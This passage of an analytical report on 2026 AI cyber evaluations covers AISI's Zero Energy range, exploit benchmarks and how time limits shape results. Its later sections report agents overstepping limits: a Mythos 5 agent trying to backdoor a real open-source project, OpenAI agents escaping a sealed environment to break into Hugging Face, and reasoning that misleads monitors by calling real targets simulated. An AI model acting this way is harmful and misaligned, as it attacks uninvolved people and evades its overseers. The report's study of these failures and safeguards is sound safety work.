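| 48 hours | 7 to 12 | 6 to 11 |

With a five-hour limit, GPT-6.2 Astra would have looked no better than Sol.

A token limit would have had a similar effect. GPT-6.2 Astra's medians imply a rate of about 4.7 million tokens an hour, although this is rough because the median time and the median token count may come from different runs. At that rate, AISI's usual limits would have lasted:

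- about half an hour with the 2.5 million tokens it uses for time horizons
- 10.5 hours with the 50 million it allows for a hacking puzzle
- 21 hours with the 100 million it allows on The Last Ones

A 50-million-token limit would have stopped at least six of the 12 runs, because the median was 73.1 million tokens.

GPT-6 Astra probably used more tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost works out to about $2.30 per million tokens. If GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost the same on average, its median run used about 187 million, and the limit from The Last Ones would have stopped more than half of its successful runs. The estimate would change if the two models' prices or proportions of cheap input tokens differed.

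At the same price, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run probably used about 22 million tokens. Every complete run on The Last Ones, which is meant to be the easier range, used at least 30 million. A harder target therefore doesn't always need a larger token budget once the model attacking it has improved.

None of the completed Astra runs failed, so AISI's limits evidently did not stop any of them. The results also show that AISI allowed GPT-6 Astra at least 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra at least 73.1 million tokens.

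### How to read GPT-5.6 Sol's failures

Help Net Security reports that Sol failed every time, but not how many attempts it made, what limits applied or how the attempts ended.

The number of attempts Sol made matters little for the comparison with GPT-6.2 Astra. If Sol made only three, the two models would have 15 runs between them, with three failures, and the probability that all three failures would be Sol's by chance is 1 in 455. Sol was almost certainly less likely than Astra to succeed under the test conditions.

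How the attempts ended matters much more, because Sol may have lacked a skill that the attack required or may have been making slow progress when it ran out of time. GPT-6 Astra took about 2.8 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra. If Sol were slower than GPT-6 Astra by the same factor, its median successful run would take about 118 hours, or nearly five days. There is no evidence that Sol would follow this pattern, but a limit that was ample for both Astra models could still have been too short for Sol.

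Irregular's tests on real software give some support to both explanations. When Irregular priced the two models' tokens equally, GPT-6 Astra's successful runs cost substantially less than Sol's, so Sol needed more tokens to succeed. GPT-6 Astra also found previously unknown flaws that Sol did not.

AISI could use the logs of the failed runs to judge whether more time would have helped. A longer run might have succeeded if Sol was still entering new systems near the end, but it would probably have added little if Sol had spent its last 20 hours repeating the same experiments.

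### Conditions that made the attack easier or harder

Zero Energy differed from a real company network in several ways, some helping the models and others making the attack harder.

| Condition | Likely effect on the attack |
|---|---|
| A router error exposed internal systems | Easier, because the models could skip the first stage |
| No security team, human or AI, responded to alerts | Easier, because nobody interrupted a run |
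| Some Windows protections, including Credential Guard, were off | Easier, by an amount that depends on the route |
| Security patches dated from before September 2026 | Easier, if a flaw fixed later was useful |
| The network was small | Easier, because there was less to search |
| The only goal was one password hash | Easier than also stealing data or staying hidden |
| There were no real users or neglected old systems | Harder, because both are common ways in |
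| The internet was off | Harder, because the models could not look up information or download tools |

The router error probably matters most, because it let a model disguise its connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected services directly. AISI had intended the models to break into the outward-facing machines first. The models still had no login credentials. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI describing this starting point as "assumed compromise", a standard setup in security testing in which the attacker already has a foothold.

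The results therefore do not show how often either model would have succeeded from outside. If the missing stage had stopped GPT-6.2 Astra half the time, for example, the model would have had about six successes instead of 12. The runs that got past that stage would also have taken longer and cost more. AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation and test two starting positions, one outside and one inside, which would measure the two parts of the attack separately.

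AISI turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that keeps stored login secrets in a protected area of memory, because it did not work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. The models were looking for a login secret, so the feature could have blocked a useful route, but it would not have affected routes that avoided the secrets it protects.

The absence of a security team matters more the longer an attack takes. A median GPT-6 Astra run started at 6 p.m. on a Friday would have finished shortly after noon on Sunday. A team watching the network all weekend would have had many chances to notice the attack, but a company that checked its alerts on Monday would have been too late. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said such attacks would be detectable but that detection helps only if defenders react in time, according to Diario TI. He also said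 the test gives no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. This is appropriate in a test of what a model can do, because safeguards affect whether it attempts an attack, but it makes the result less representative of the public version. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports that, according to OpenAI, the public version has stricter limits and users need separate verification for its cyber features.

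Favourable conditions make a success weaker evidence of a model's ability. If Sol ran on the same misconfigured network, its failure is stronger evidence that it could not complete the attack from outside in the same time, because it failed even with the head start.

AISI says the results "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling". It expects that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve them. It did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on Zero Energy was already at its maximum, so such changes could only have made its runs faster or cheaper, though they would matter more on a harder network. The results are also a floor only for the attack AISI tested, which started with access to internal systems and faced no security team.

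Infosecurity Magazine reports that Haigh thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. He considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own. This is a judgement about the security practices the NCSC commonly sees, since AISI tested only one network, which lacked the cloud services most companies use.

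### One lost run and a four-day test window

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an infrastructure problem that AISI describes as unrelated to the test. AISI excluded the run from the success rate, which is reasonable if the model did not cause the fault. Counting it as a failure would have lowered the rate from 100% to 92%.

Longer runs are more likely to be ended by a fault like this. If the average run lasted about as long as the median, the two Astra models completed roughly 650 hours of runs with one fault. At that rate, a fault would end about 2% of 15.4-hour runs, 6% of 42.6-hour runs and 23% of week-long runs. These estimates are very uncertain because they rest on a single fault. Evaluators can reduce the loss by regularly saving the state of the model's work and of the network, so that they can resume an interrupted run.

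Lost runs can also bias the results toward faster times, because slower runs are exposed to faults for longer and so tend to be the ones lost. Only one run out of 12 was lost, so the effect on GPT-6 Astra's median is probably small.

The time available for testing sets another limit. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, from 10 to 13 November, and Diario TI gives the same dates. Twelve runs at the median length take about 185 hours, but four full days contain only 96, so AISI must have run at least two copies of the range at once for much of the window.

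A slower model would have needed far more copies. At GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours, only two runs fit back to back into 96 hours, so 12 runs would have required at least six copies. Adding copies doesn't give any single run more time, so a model that needed five days to complete the attack would have failed every run in a four-day window, whatever its token budget.

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability when it released the model in mid-November, about two weeks before AISI published its results. AISI said the results supported that rating for both Astra models.

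### A forecast that failed within the year

Engadget reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer. According to CursDeGuvernare, AISI had revised its forecasts of cyber progress upward throughout the year, but the models still advanced faster than it predicted.

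OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, five months after AISI reported the first complete run on The Last Ones. If AISI made its prediction after that release, a model that could solve the range was already available.

The forecast was presumably about the network AISI intended to build, but the models attacked one with an error in its router. Nobody yet knows whether either Astra model could solve the intended version, so the error may partly explain why the result was surprising. If all three models attacked the same version, the error cannot explain why the Astra models succeeded and Sol did not.

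A range with a single pass-or-fail goal also gives forecasters little warning. Sol scored zero, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of completed runs. Intermediate goals, such as entering each of the three forests, could have shown whether Sol was close to succeeding.

Help Net Security reports that Haigh has made a new forecast based on these results. He thinks open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, will probably match the Astra models' cyber capabilities during 2027. He relies on AISI's estimate that open models trail the leading ones by four to six months. If so, they would catch up with GPT-6 Astra between January and March, counting from its release. The gap was nearly seven months when AISI compared models on its ranges, which would move the date to April. Zero Energy is more like those ranges than like short puzzles, so the later date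 is probably the better guide, although AISI based that comparison on only a few ranges.

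## Vulnerability research measured in hours

The first successful run on Zero Energy proved that the network could be taken over. When evaluators ask a model to find unknown vulnerabilities in real software, such as the current version of a browser, they don't know in advance whether it contains one the model could exploit, so a failed run may mean that there was nothing to find. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is the program or input that uses it, for example to run the attacker's code on someone else's computer.

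Human task time is also unreliable here, because evaluators can't time experts on a flaw that nobody has found. Records of how long people took to find known flaws leave out the searches that found nothing, so they understate how long the work takes.

Progress may come only at the end of a run. A model could read source code for 28 hours without result and then find a flaw in the next hour. At hour 28, its log might look much like that of a model that would never find one.

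Two public benchmarks, ExploitGym and ExploitBench, remove most of the search for vulnerabilities by giving the model a known flaw. They test whether it can write the exploit.

### ExploitGym at two hours and at six

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collects 898 flaws that developers have since fixed. They come from open-source programs, the Linux kernel and V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw. It has one attempt of up to two hours to write an exploit and use it to retrieve a flag.

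In the main tests, with standard defences switched off, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 on 120 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 15. Mythos Preview reached the two-hour limit on 24% of tasks and GPT-5.5 on 36%. If all of those timeouts were failures, then without the limit Mythos Preview would have succeeded on between 17% and 41% of tasks, and GPT-5.5 on between 13% and 49%. These ranges overlap, so the two-hour scores don't show which model is better at writing exploits.

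Wang and colleagues also ran Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 with six hours per task. Opus 4.6 levelled off at about 15 successes within the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still gaining well after two hours, with no clear plateau. All the models together had solved 190 different tasks in the two-hour runs, and the six-hour runs raised that total to 239. Mythos Preview must have solved most of the 49 additional tasks, because Opus 4.6 solved so few. If the six-hour runs started afresh, some of the gain may come from a second attempt.

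More time would have done little for Claude Opus 4.7, which spent an average of 14 minutes per task, often because it decided that the flaw was not exploitable and stopped. It solved seven tasks, fewer than the older Opus 4.6. Some of its verdicts may have been correct, since Wang and colleagues do not have a working exploit for every task. The highest possible score is therefore unknown, and a model's curve could flatten either because the model has reached its limit or because the remaining flaws are not exploitable.

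The score also leaves out some successful attacks, because an exploit counts only if an AI judge finds that it used the supplied flaw. Mythos Preview retrieved 226 flags and GPT-5.5 retrieved 210, many of them through other flaws that the models found. These flag totals are more relevant than the score to an evaluator who wants to know whether a model could break into a given program by any route.

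OpenAI caps tokens in its ExploitGym runs but sets no time limit, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists success rates in one table of 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 22.0% for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic limits its ExploitGym runs by time, so the gap between Opus 5 and OpenAI's models may partly reflect the different limits.

### Partial credit on ExploitBench

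ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in V8, with V8's defences switched on. It divides the work on each flaw into 16 "capability flags", from triggering the flaw to running arbitrary code, so an unfinished attempt still earns a score. Each run has a limit of 300 turns.

A model can use up much of a timeout on a single long stretch of reasoning. The standard five-hour timeout allows an average of one minute per turn over 300 turns, so a model that takes two minutes per turn would reach it after 150. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 explains that Anthropic raised the timeout to 12 hours so that the turn limit would still determine when a run ended.

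Anthropic made ten runs per flaw. In half of them, if the model stopped early without a full exploit, the scaffold prompted it to keep trying. The table gives the average number of flags from those "nudged" runs and the full exploits from all 410 runs.

| Model | Average flags out of 16, nudged runs | Full exploits in 410 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 12.61 | 222 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 10.80 | 132 |
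| Claude Opus 5 | 10.14 | 99 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.56 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.18 | 0 |

Nudging raised the average by about 5% for Opus 5 and 7% for Mythos 5.1, so early stopping cost both models a little.

The steps differ greatly in difficulty. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) found that every model could trigger the flaws, but only Mythos Preview could reliably get past the barrier that V8 puts around a web page's data.

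GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts ends in a full exploit, so the score is not a success rate per run. OpenAI also suspects the result is inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the supplied flaw and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. On that test, noze gives scores of 39.0% for Astra and 11.5% for Sol. Part of the drop from 100% may come from a difference in scoring, since OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of full exploits. Recall can also shorten runs, because remembering a published exploit is presumably much faster than devising one.

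### How a short limit can hide a difference

Anthropic ran Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on ExploitGym, each with two-hour and six-hour limits. It describes Opus 5 as "approaching Mythos 5 under a 2-hour budget". In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the system card, thezvi interprets Anthropic's chart of the results as showing that Opus 5 falls behind at six hours.

Two of Anthropic's other tests make the second half plausible. In its OSS-Fuzz test, models search open-source programs for flaws without hints. Opus 5 made some progress on 79.4% of targets and Mythos 5 on 80.0%, but Opus 5 earned the top score on only four targets, against 13 for Mythos 5. In a test on the Firefox browser, where the models start from known crashes, Opus 5 produced a full exploit in 52% of attempts and Mythos 5 in 88%. The models performed similarly at the early stages of an attack, but Mythos 5 did much better at the later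 ones. If the later stages take longer, a short time limit would cut them off and make the models look alike. Anthropic did not vary the time limit in either test, so the results support this pattern only indirectly.

Suppose one model can exploit 60 flaws within two hours and 150 within six, while a weaker model can exploit 58 within two hours and 75 within six. An evaluator who stopped the runs at two hours would call the models roughly equal, even though the first can exploit twice as many flaws in six hours.

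A short time limit can also make scores differ for reasons unrelated to skill. If the stronger model ran on servers half as fast, every exploit would take it twice as long. In two hours, it would finish only the tasks that used to take it less than an hour, and it might score below the weaker model.

Tests that are too easy also hide differences between models. Epoch AI notes that many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were near their maximum scores, although Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. Mythos 5.1 is approaching the maximum on the Firefox test, where Anthropic reports 245 full exploits in 250 attempts.

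### A browser exploit after 29 hours

OpenAI also tested Astra on widely used software with no known flaw to start from. The targets included a browser and the core of an operating system, neither of which OpenAI names. Astra received the goal, the source code, working copies of the software, common research tools and web access. It could divide the work among up to 64 subagents, which are copies of a model that work on parts of a task.

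OpenAI's experts supervised the runs for safety and checked the results. They could not share knowledge or ideas with the model or influence the direction of its research. This rule excluded most of what an expert usually contributes to AI-assisted research, such as suggesting where to look and steering the model away from dead ends.

After 29 hours, Astra had built a working chain of exploits that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's defences. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the public version, which took another 12 hours. Astra would have failed under a 24-hour limit, and under a 36-hour limit it would have succeeded only against the weaker copy.

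The experts affected the outcome in one way, by noticing that the first success was against an incomplete target. OpenAI then gave the model a new goal. Their intervention and the new goal added no technical ideas, but an unsupervised model might have stopped at 29 hours with an exploit that failed on real users' browsers.

Astra wrote a working exploit for the operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI's two accounts differ on how many flaws the exploit used. *Path to Astra* (2026) says Astra combined several, while the system card mentions several discoveries but only one flaw in the finished exploit.

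These results prove that Astra could do this work at least once per target, but they do not establish its success rate. OpenAI does not report how many runs it made or how many other targets it tried. The exact 95% interval for the success rate is 16% to 100% if OpenAI made only one run on each of these two targets and tried no others, and 3% to 56% if the two successes came from ten runs.

The run times are just as uncertain. If a search is equally likely to succeed in any hour, however long it has already lasted, one success after 29 hours is compatible, at the 95% level, with an average search time between about 8 hours and more than 1,100 hours.

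OpenAI's Sandbox Bench does provide a success rate for flaws that were, with one exception, previously unknown. Its 22 targets are modelled on software in OpenAI's internal systems. Astra succeeded on ten and Sol on one. However, the targets are only a first layer of protection, and an attacker in OpenAI's own systems would still face others.

### FrontierCyber: real targets sorted by predicted difficulty

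Irregular tested Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on current software and hardware. Each challenge has a security goal that Irregular can check, such as running code on a database server, but no planted flaw or intended solution. Irregular cannot rely on a known solution to judge a challenge's difficulty, so it sorts them by predicted difficulty. Astra solved 86 challenges and Sol solved 34.

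| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

The predictions don't match the models' results well. Sol did no worse on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Human experts may still find the tiers accurate, but an evaluator could not use them in place of human task time to fit a time horizon, because the models' success does not fall steadily as the tiers get harder.

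The Elite tier has too few challenges to show that Astra can't solve problems at that level. Astra solved none of the seven, but the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate extends to 41%. If the Elite challenges were as hard for Astra as the Hard ones, it would have had only a 3% chance of failing all seven, so they are probably harder. The same calculation gives 27% for Sol, which is weak evidence that they are harder for Sol.

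Some solved challenges covered only part of a complete attack. In one, Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a common browser and ran its own code inside the affected process. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox for that challenge, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox. On an up-to-date phone, Astra found that an app with permission only to read text messages could change or delete them, which is far less than control of the phone. The number of solved challenges therefore includes attacks of very different severity.

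Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI reports two on targets that it calls hardened. The tests differed in several ways:

| | OpenAI's expert-led tests | FrontierCyber |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | A browser and an operating system | 226 challenges on software and hardware |
| Defences | Official browser release; hardened operating-system setup | Varied; browser sandbox off in at least one solved challenge |
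| Run time reported | 29 hours plus 12; within 12 hours | None |
| Help for the model | Source code, web access, up to 64 subagents | No public internet access |
| Human guidance | New goal after the first browser success | None reported |

The results are compatible. "Hardened" has no agreed threshold, and neither organisation names its targets, so Irregular's may have been better protected. OpenAI may also have given the model more time and computation per target.

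The defences alone could account for a large difference. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful ExploitGym tasks with standard defences switched on, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. Some of the failed tasks may have become impossible, while others may only have needed more than two hours. Rerunning Irregular's hardened targets with the time, source code and subagents that OpenAI allowed could help separate these explanations.

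### How much work fits into an hour

Models do different amounts of work even under the same time limit. Wang and colleagues report how many times each model was called and how long it ran, averaged over all ExploitGym tasks. The last column is the ratio of the two.

| Model | Calls per task | Minutes per task | Calls per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 375 | 70 | 323 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 286 | 67 | 257 |
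| Claude Mythos Preview | 289 | 102 | 170 |
| GLM-5.1 | 246 | 118 | 125 |

GPT-5.5 made about 2.6 times as many calls per hour as GLM-5.1, but calls differ in length, so it did not necessarily do 2.6 times as much useful work. The two-hour limit clearly affected the models differently. GLM-5.1's runs averaged 118 of a possible 120 minutes, so nearly all of them must have ended at or near the limit. Its four successes are therefore a less reliable measure of its ability than they would be if it had stopped on its own.

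Faster servers allow more calls per hour, but compiling a large program or running a test takes the same time however fast the model writes. In a ten-hour run with six hours of waiting for tools, doubling the model's speed would save only two hours. Anthropic stops any single tool command in ExploitBench after 30 minutes, which could cut short a slow but legitimate computation.

Subagents make hours even harder to compare. Astra's first browser exploit took 29 hours of elapsed time, but with up to 64 subagents, it could have involved as much as 1,856 hours of subagent work, depending on how many ran at once.

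Dividing the work helps more with searching, where subagents can read different parts of a program, than with writing the exploit, where each step may depend on the one before. If a search took 200 hours of work that divides evenly, and the exploit then took 20 hours that cannot be divided, one agent would need 220 hours, ten would need 40, and 64 would need about 23. An evaluator therefore can't work out from the 29-hour figure how long Astra would take alone, or how much faster it would be with a thousand subagents.

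Astra spent 41 hours on the browser, close to its median of 42.6 hours on Zero Energy, but this does not mean that the two tasks need a similar amount of work. The browser run had web access and could use many subagents, while AISI switched off the internet on Zero Energy. A fair comparison would need the total tokens used by all agents, the number of agents working at the same time, and the hours spent waiting for tools.

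## Long runs that reached systems outside the test

A longer run shows more of what a model can do, but it also gives the model more time to act outside the test. In the summer of 2026, AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had attacked real people or organisations during cyber evaluations. Shorter runs might have prevented some of these attacks.

### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test that compared an existing cyber range with a new one. AISI ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 runs in all, with internet access and with the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. In ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, an agent (one copy of a model at work in a run) took unsanctioned action on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, of which Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run.

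In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project that had no connection to the test, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). A member of the public warned about the code while the agent was still working, and the project's maintainer rejected it. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

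AISI noticed the problem on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. It had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the evaluation. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

AISI writes that the 19 actions "were not separate incidents" and traces most of them to one line of activity by one agent. Once that agent had decided to attack the project, it took several unsanctioned actions that all depended on that plan. The total depends on how finely AISI divided the agent's behaviour into actions.

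Counting affected runs instead gives ten, but these aren't fully independent either. One Mythos 5 agent left login credentials in a public place, and agents in three other runs, including Sol's, found and used them. In some runs, the same mistake in the task prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that four Mythos 5 runs independently took the same kind of unsanctioned action as Sol, so the behaviour was more than one agent's accident.

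### Hugging Face and Anthropic's disclosures

OpenAI's case involved many agents at once. During an internal evaluation, they escaped an environment that was meant to be sealed and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. METR's independent investigation, published the same month, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

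SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Hugging Face recovered roughly 17,600 agent actions. That is about 25 per participating agent, and many agents may therefore have contributed only briefly. Limiting each agent's time does little when hundreds work in parallel and share what they find, as these did.

Anthropic found its cases by reviewing records of 141,006 past evaluation runs. The review, published on 30 July, identified three incidents against real organisations. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the evaluations went back to April. SC Media reported that two of the affected organisations had not noticed the incidents until Anthropic told them. Anthropic later counted four incidents, all in evaluations that the same partner had built and mistakenly connected to the internet. A wider search found no others as severe.

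| Case | How long it lasted | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: open-source project | 34 hours | A member of the public, while it was under way; AISI on 28 July |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July; OpenAI, which traced it to its own agents on 20 July |
| Anthropic: first three incidents | No run length given in The Hacker News' account | Anthropic, in the review it published on 30 July |

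In all three cases, the evaluator found out late. AISI could stop its agents within an hour of looking, but by then the most active one had been working on its attack for more than a day.

### What a constant hazard predicts

The simplest argument for shorter runs assumes that a model has a constant chance per hour, *h*, of starting an unsanctioned action, however long it has already worked. The chance of at least one in *t* hours is then

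*P* = 1 − exp(−*ht*).

Ten of the 122 runs (8.2%) were affected. If every run had lasted 24 hours (an invented figure), *h* would be about 0.0036, or one incident per 280 hours. The table applies that hazard to other run lengths.

| Length of each run | Chance of an incident in one run | Runs affected out of 122 | Chance of at least one incident in 122 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.4% | 0.4 | 35% |
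| 6 hours | 2.1% | 2.6 | 93% |
| 12 hours | 4.2% | 5.1 | 99.5% |
| 24 hours | 8.2% | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 48 hours | 15.7% | 19 | over 99.9% |

Halving the length of a run roughly halves the chance of an incident in that run. But for an evaluator who wants no incidents at all, the chance of any incident in 122 runs (last column) matters more, and it barely falls until the runs are very short. To bring it below 5%, AISI would have had to stop each run after about seven minutes.

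Under this formula, risk depends only on the total number of hours. Ten five-hour runs carry the same risk as one 50-hour run, so dividing a long run into short ones does not reduce the risk.

### Why the hazard was not constant

If all 122 runs were the same length and an unsanctioned action was equally likely at any point in any run, 19 such actions scattered at random would fall in about 18 different runs. The chance that they would fall in ten or fewer is about 1 in 18 million. Unequal run lengths could explain some of the clustering, but AISI's account shows that the main cause was that one unsanctioned action made the next far more likely.

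The hazard also depends on the model. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected, one of Sol's 35, and none of the other 44. The Hacker News cautions that AISI may not have tested the models under matching conditions. A later experiment at AISI did put them through the same scenarios. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges with no connection to the real internet. Each began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, like the summaries that context compaction produces in a long run. The share of runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task was:

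- 60% for Mythos 5
- 32% for GPT-6 Astra
- 8% for Claude Opus 4.8
- 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol
- 1% for Claude Opus 5
- 0.3% for Mythos 5.1
- none for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5

If the hazard were constant within each run, Mythos 5.1 would have to work about 300 times as long as Mythos 5 to reach the same 60%. On these figures, the choice of model matters far more than any realistic choice of time limit. But the low rates may not hold in a real test, because the newer Anthropic models often suspected that the scenarios were testing their alignment. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also hard to interpret, because the model stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

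The test environment makes an even larger difference. Anthropic's first review found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or one in 47,000, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in one run in 12, a rate about 3,900 times as high. Even if AISI's runs had lasted 100 times as long and risk rose in proportion to run length, a factor of about 39 would remain unexplained. AISI had a lower threshold for what it counted and had deliberately given its agents internet access. According to SC Media, Irregular found that the incidents its customers disclosed came from the same fault in one evaluation scenario. Runs without that fault may have had almost no risk of such incidents, however long they lasted.

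The risk that an agent reaches systems outside the test may rise during a run. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 stated more often that its target was simulated as the task went on, although the evidence did not support that claim. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards solutions that break the rules, and a model usually learns that a task is near-impossible by failing at it for a while. But in some of AISI's runs, the agent went outside the test even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

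How much a time limit helps depends on this pattern. Suppose again that 8.2% of 24-hour runs go wrong, and the evaluator cuts them to 12 hours:

- with a constant hazard, 4.2% go wrong
- with a hazard that rises in proportion to the time elapsed, 2.1% do
- if the runs that go wrong all do so in the first few hours, 8.2% still do

AISI could begin to tell these patterns apart by recording how many hours passed before each of the ten runs first reached a system outside the test, and comparing those times with the lengths of the other 112 runs.

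### What a time limit can and cannot stop

A time limit prevents an attack only if it expires before the attack begins. The 34 hours cover only the time the Mythos 5 agent spent pursuing the project, so we can't tell from them how short the limit would have had to be. A 24-hour limit would have cut at least ten hours from the attack, but it would have prevented the attack only if the agent had already been working for at least 24 hours when it found the project.

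Once an attack has begun, catching it early helps more than a time limit. If an attack is equally likely to start at any point in a 48-hour run and nobody is monitoring it, the attack lasts 24 hours on average. Monitoring that ends the run within an hour of the first unsanctioned action reduces this to an hour at most. With a time limit alone, an evaluator would need to stop every run after two hours to reduce the average to one hour.

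A run can affect systems outside the test before any practical limit would end it. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a malicious package that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 real systems within an hour. Ending the model's run would not have withdrawn the package.

A fresh start may not help if the new run starts from the old run's conclusions. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from AISI's incident when Mythos 5 was about to submit its code, then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With simulated tools and only 50 more turns allowed, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in three of 25 samples (12%, exact 95% confidence interval 3% to 31%). The instruction helped a great deal but could not replace a barrier that works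 regardless of what the model concludes.

Monitoring is also difficult in a cyber evaluation because permitted and forbidden actions both look like attacks, so a monitor needs information about the boundaries of the test. A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it, if the reasoning wrongly concludes that the target is simulated. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour for this reason.

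### The cost of stopping early

Shorter runs also miss late successes, such as most of GPT-6 Astra's on Zero Energy. In the constant-hazard example, cutting runs from 48 hours to 24 lowers the chance of an incident per run from about 16% to 8%, but the evaluator would lose much of the evidence about what a slow model can do.

Isolating a test from the internet reduces the risk of a long run without shortening it, so a slow model still has the time it might need to succeed. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, and the agents could work for two days without an open route to anyone outside. Isolation can fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents left a sealed environment. It also makes a test less realistic, because human attackers have the internet.

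### What evaluators changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026), it announced that most evaluation activity could resume after three changes: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of evaluations as they run, and a reassessment of how it designs its tests and their environments. Evaluators now have to justify giving a model internet access, which used to be the default in AISI's cyber ranges. The Hacker News reports that AISI had delayed work on a list of permitted sites since April while it gave priority to building harder ranges.

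AISI planned live monitoring, in which a second model reviews each proposed action before the scaffold carries it out. Reviewing logs can identify problems only after they have happened. AISI also planned to check that each task is correctly specified and can be solved by the intended route. These checks address the faulty prompt directly, and may do more than a time limit to keep agents from searching for forbidden routes.

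Irregular fixed its faulty scenario, notified those affected and described further work on rechecking its environments. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to assess its agents' behaviour independently (OpenAI, 2026), and AISI arranged for METR to review its own incident.

On 16 October, three US government agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of highly capable AI agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should let agents reach only approved network addresses and set policies for shutting them down after unintended activity or a monitoring failure. Operators should also confirm that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting the agents.

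The three changes AISI lists do not include a limit on run length, and The Vanguard USA mentions no such limit among the American practices. Both approaches end a run because of an agent's actions or a failed safeguard. AISI evidently did not adopt a short limit for every test, since the Zero Energy results it published in December include runs of more than 42 hours.

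## Estimating an upper bound before release, with GPT-6 Astra as the case

A developer that wants to release a model without its strictest safeguards has to argue that the model lacks the capability those safeguards guard against. That argument needs an upper bound on the capability, but almost every test result is a lower bound. OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 and settled it without finding an upper bound.

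### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the highest threshold, Critical, if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems, without human intervention
- it can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets, given only a broad goal

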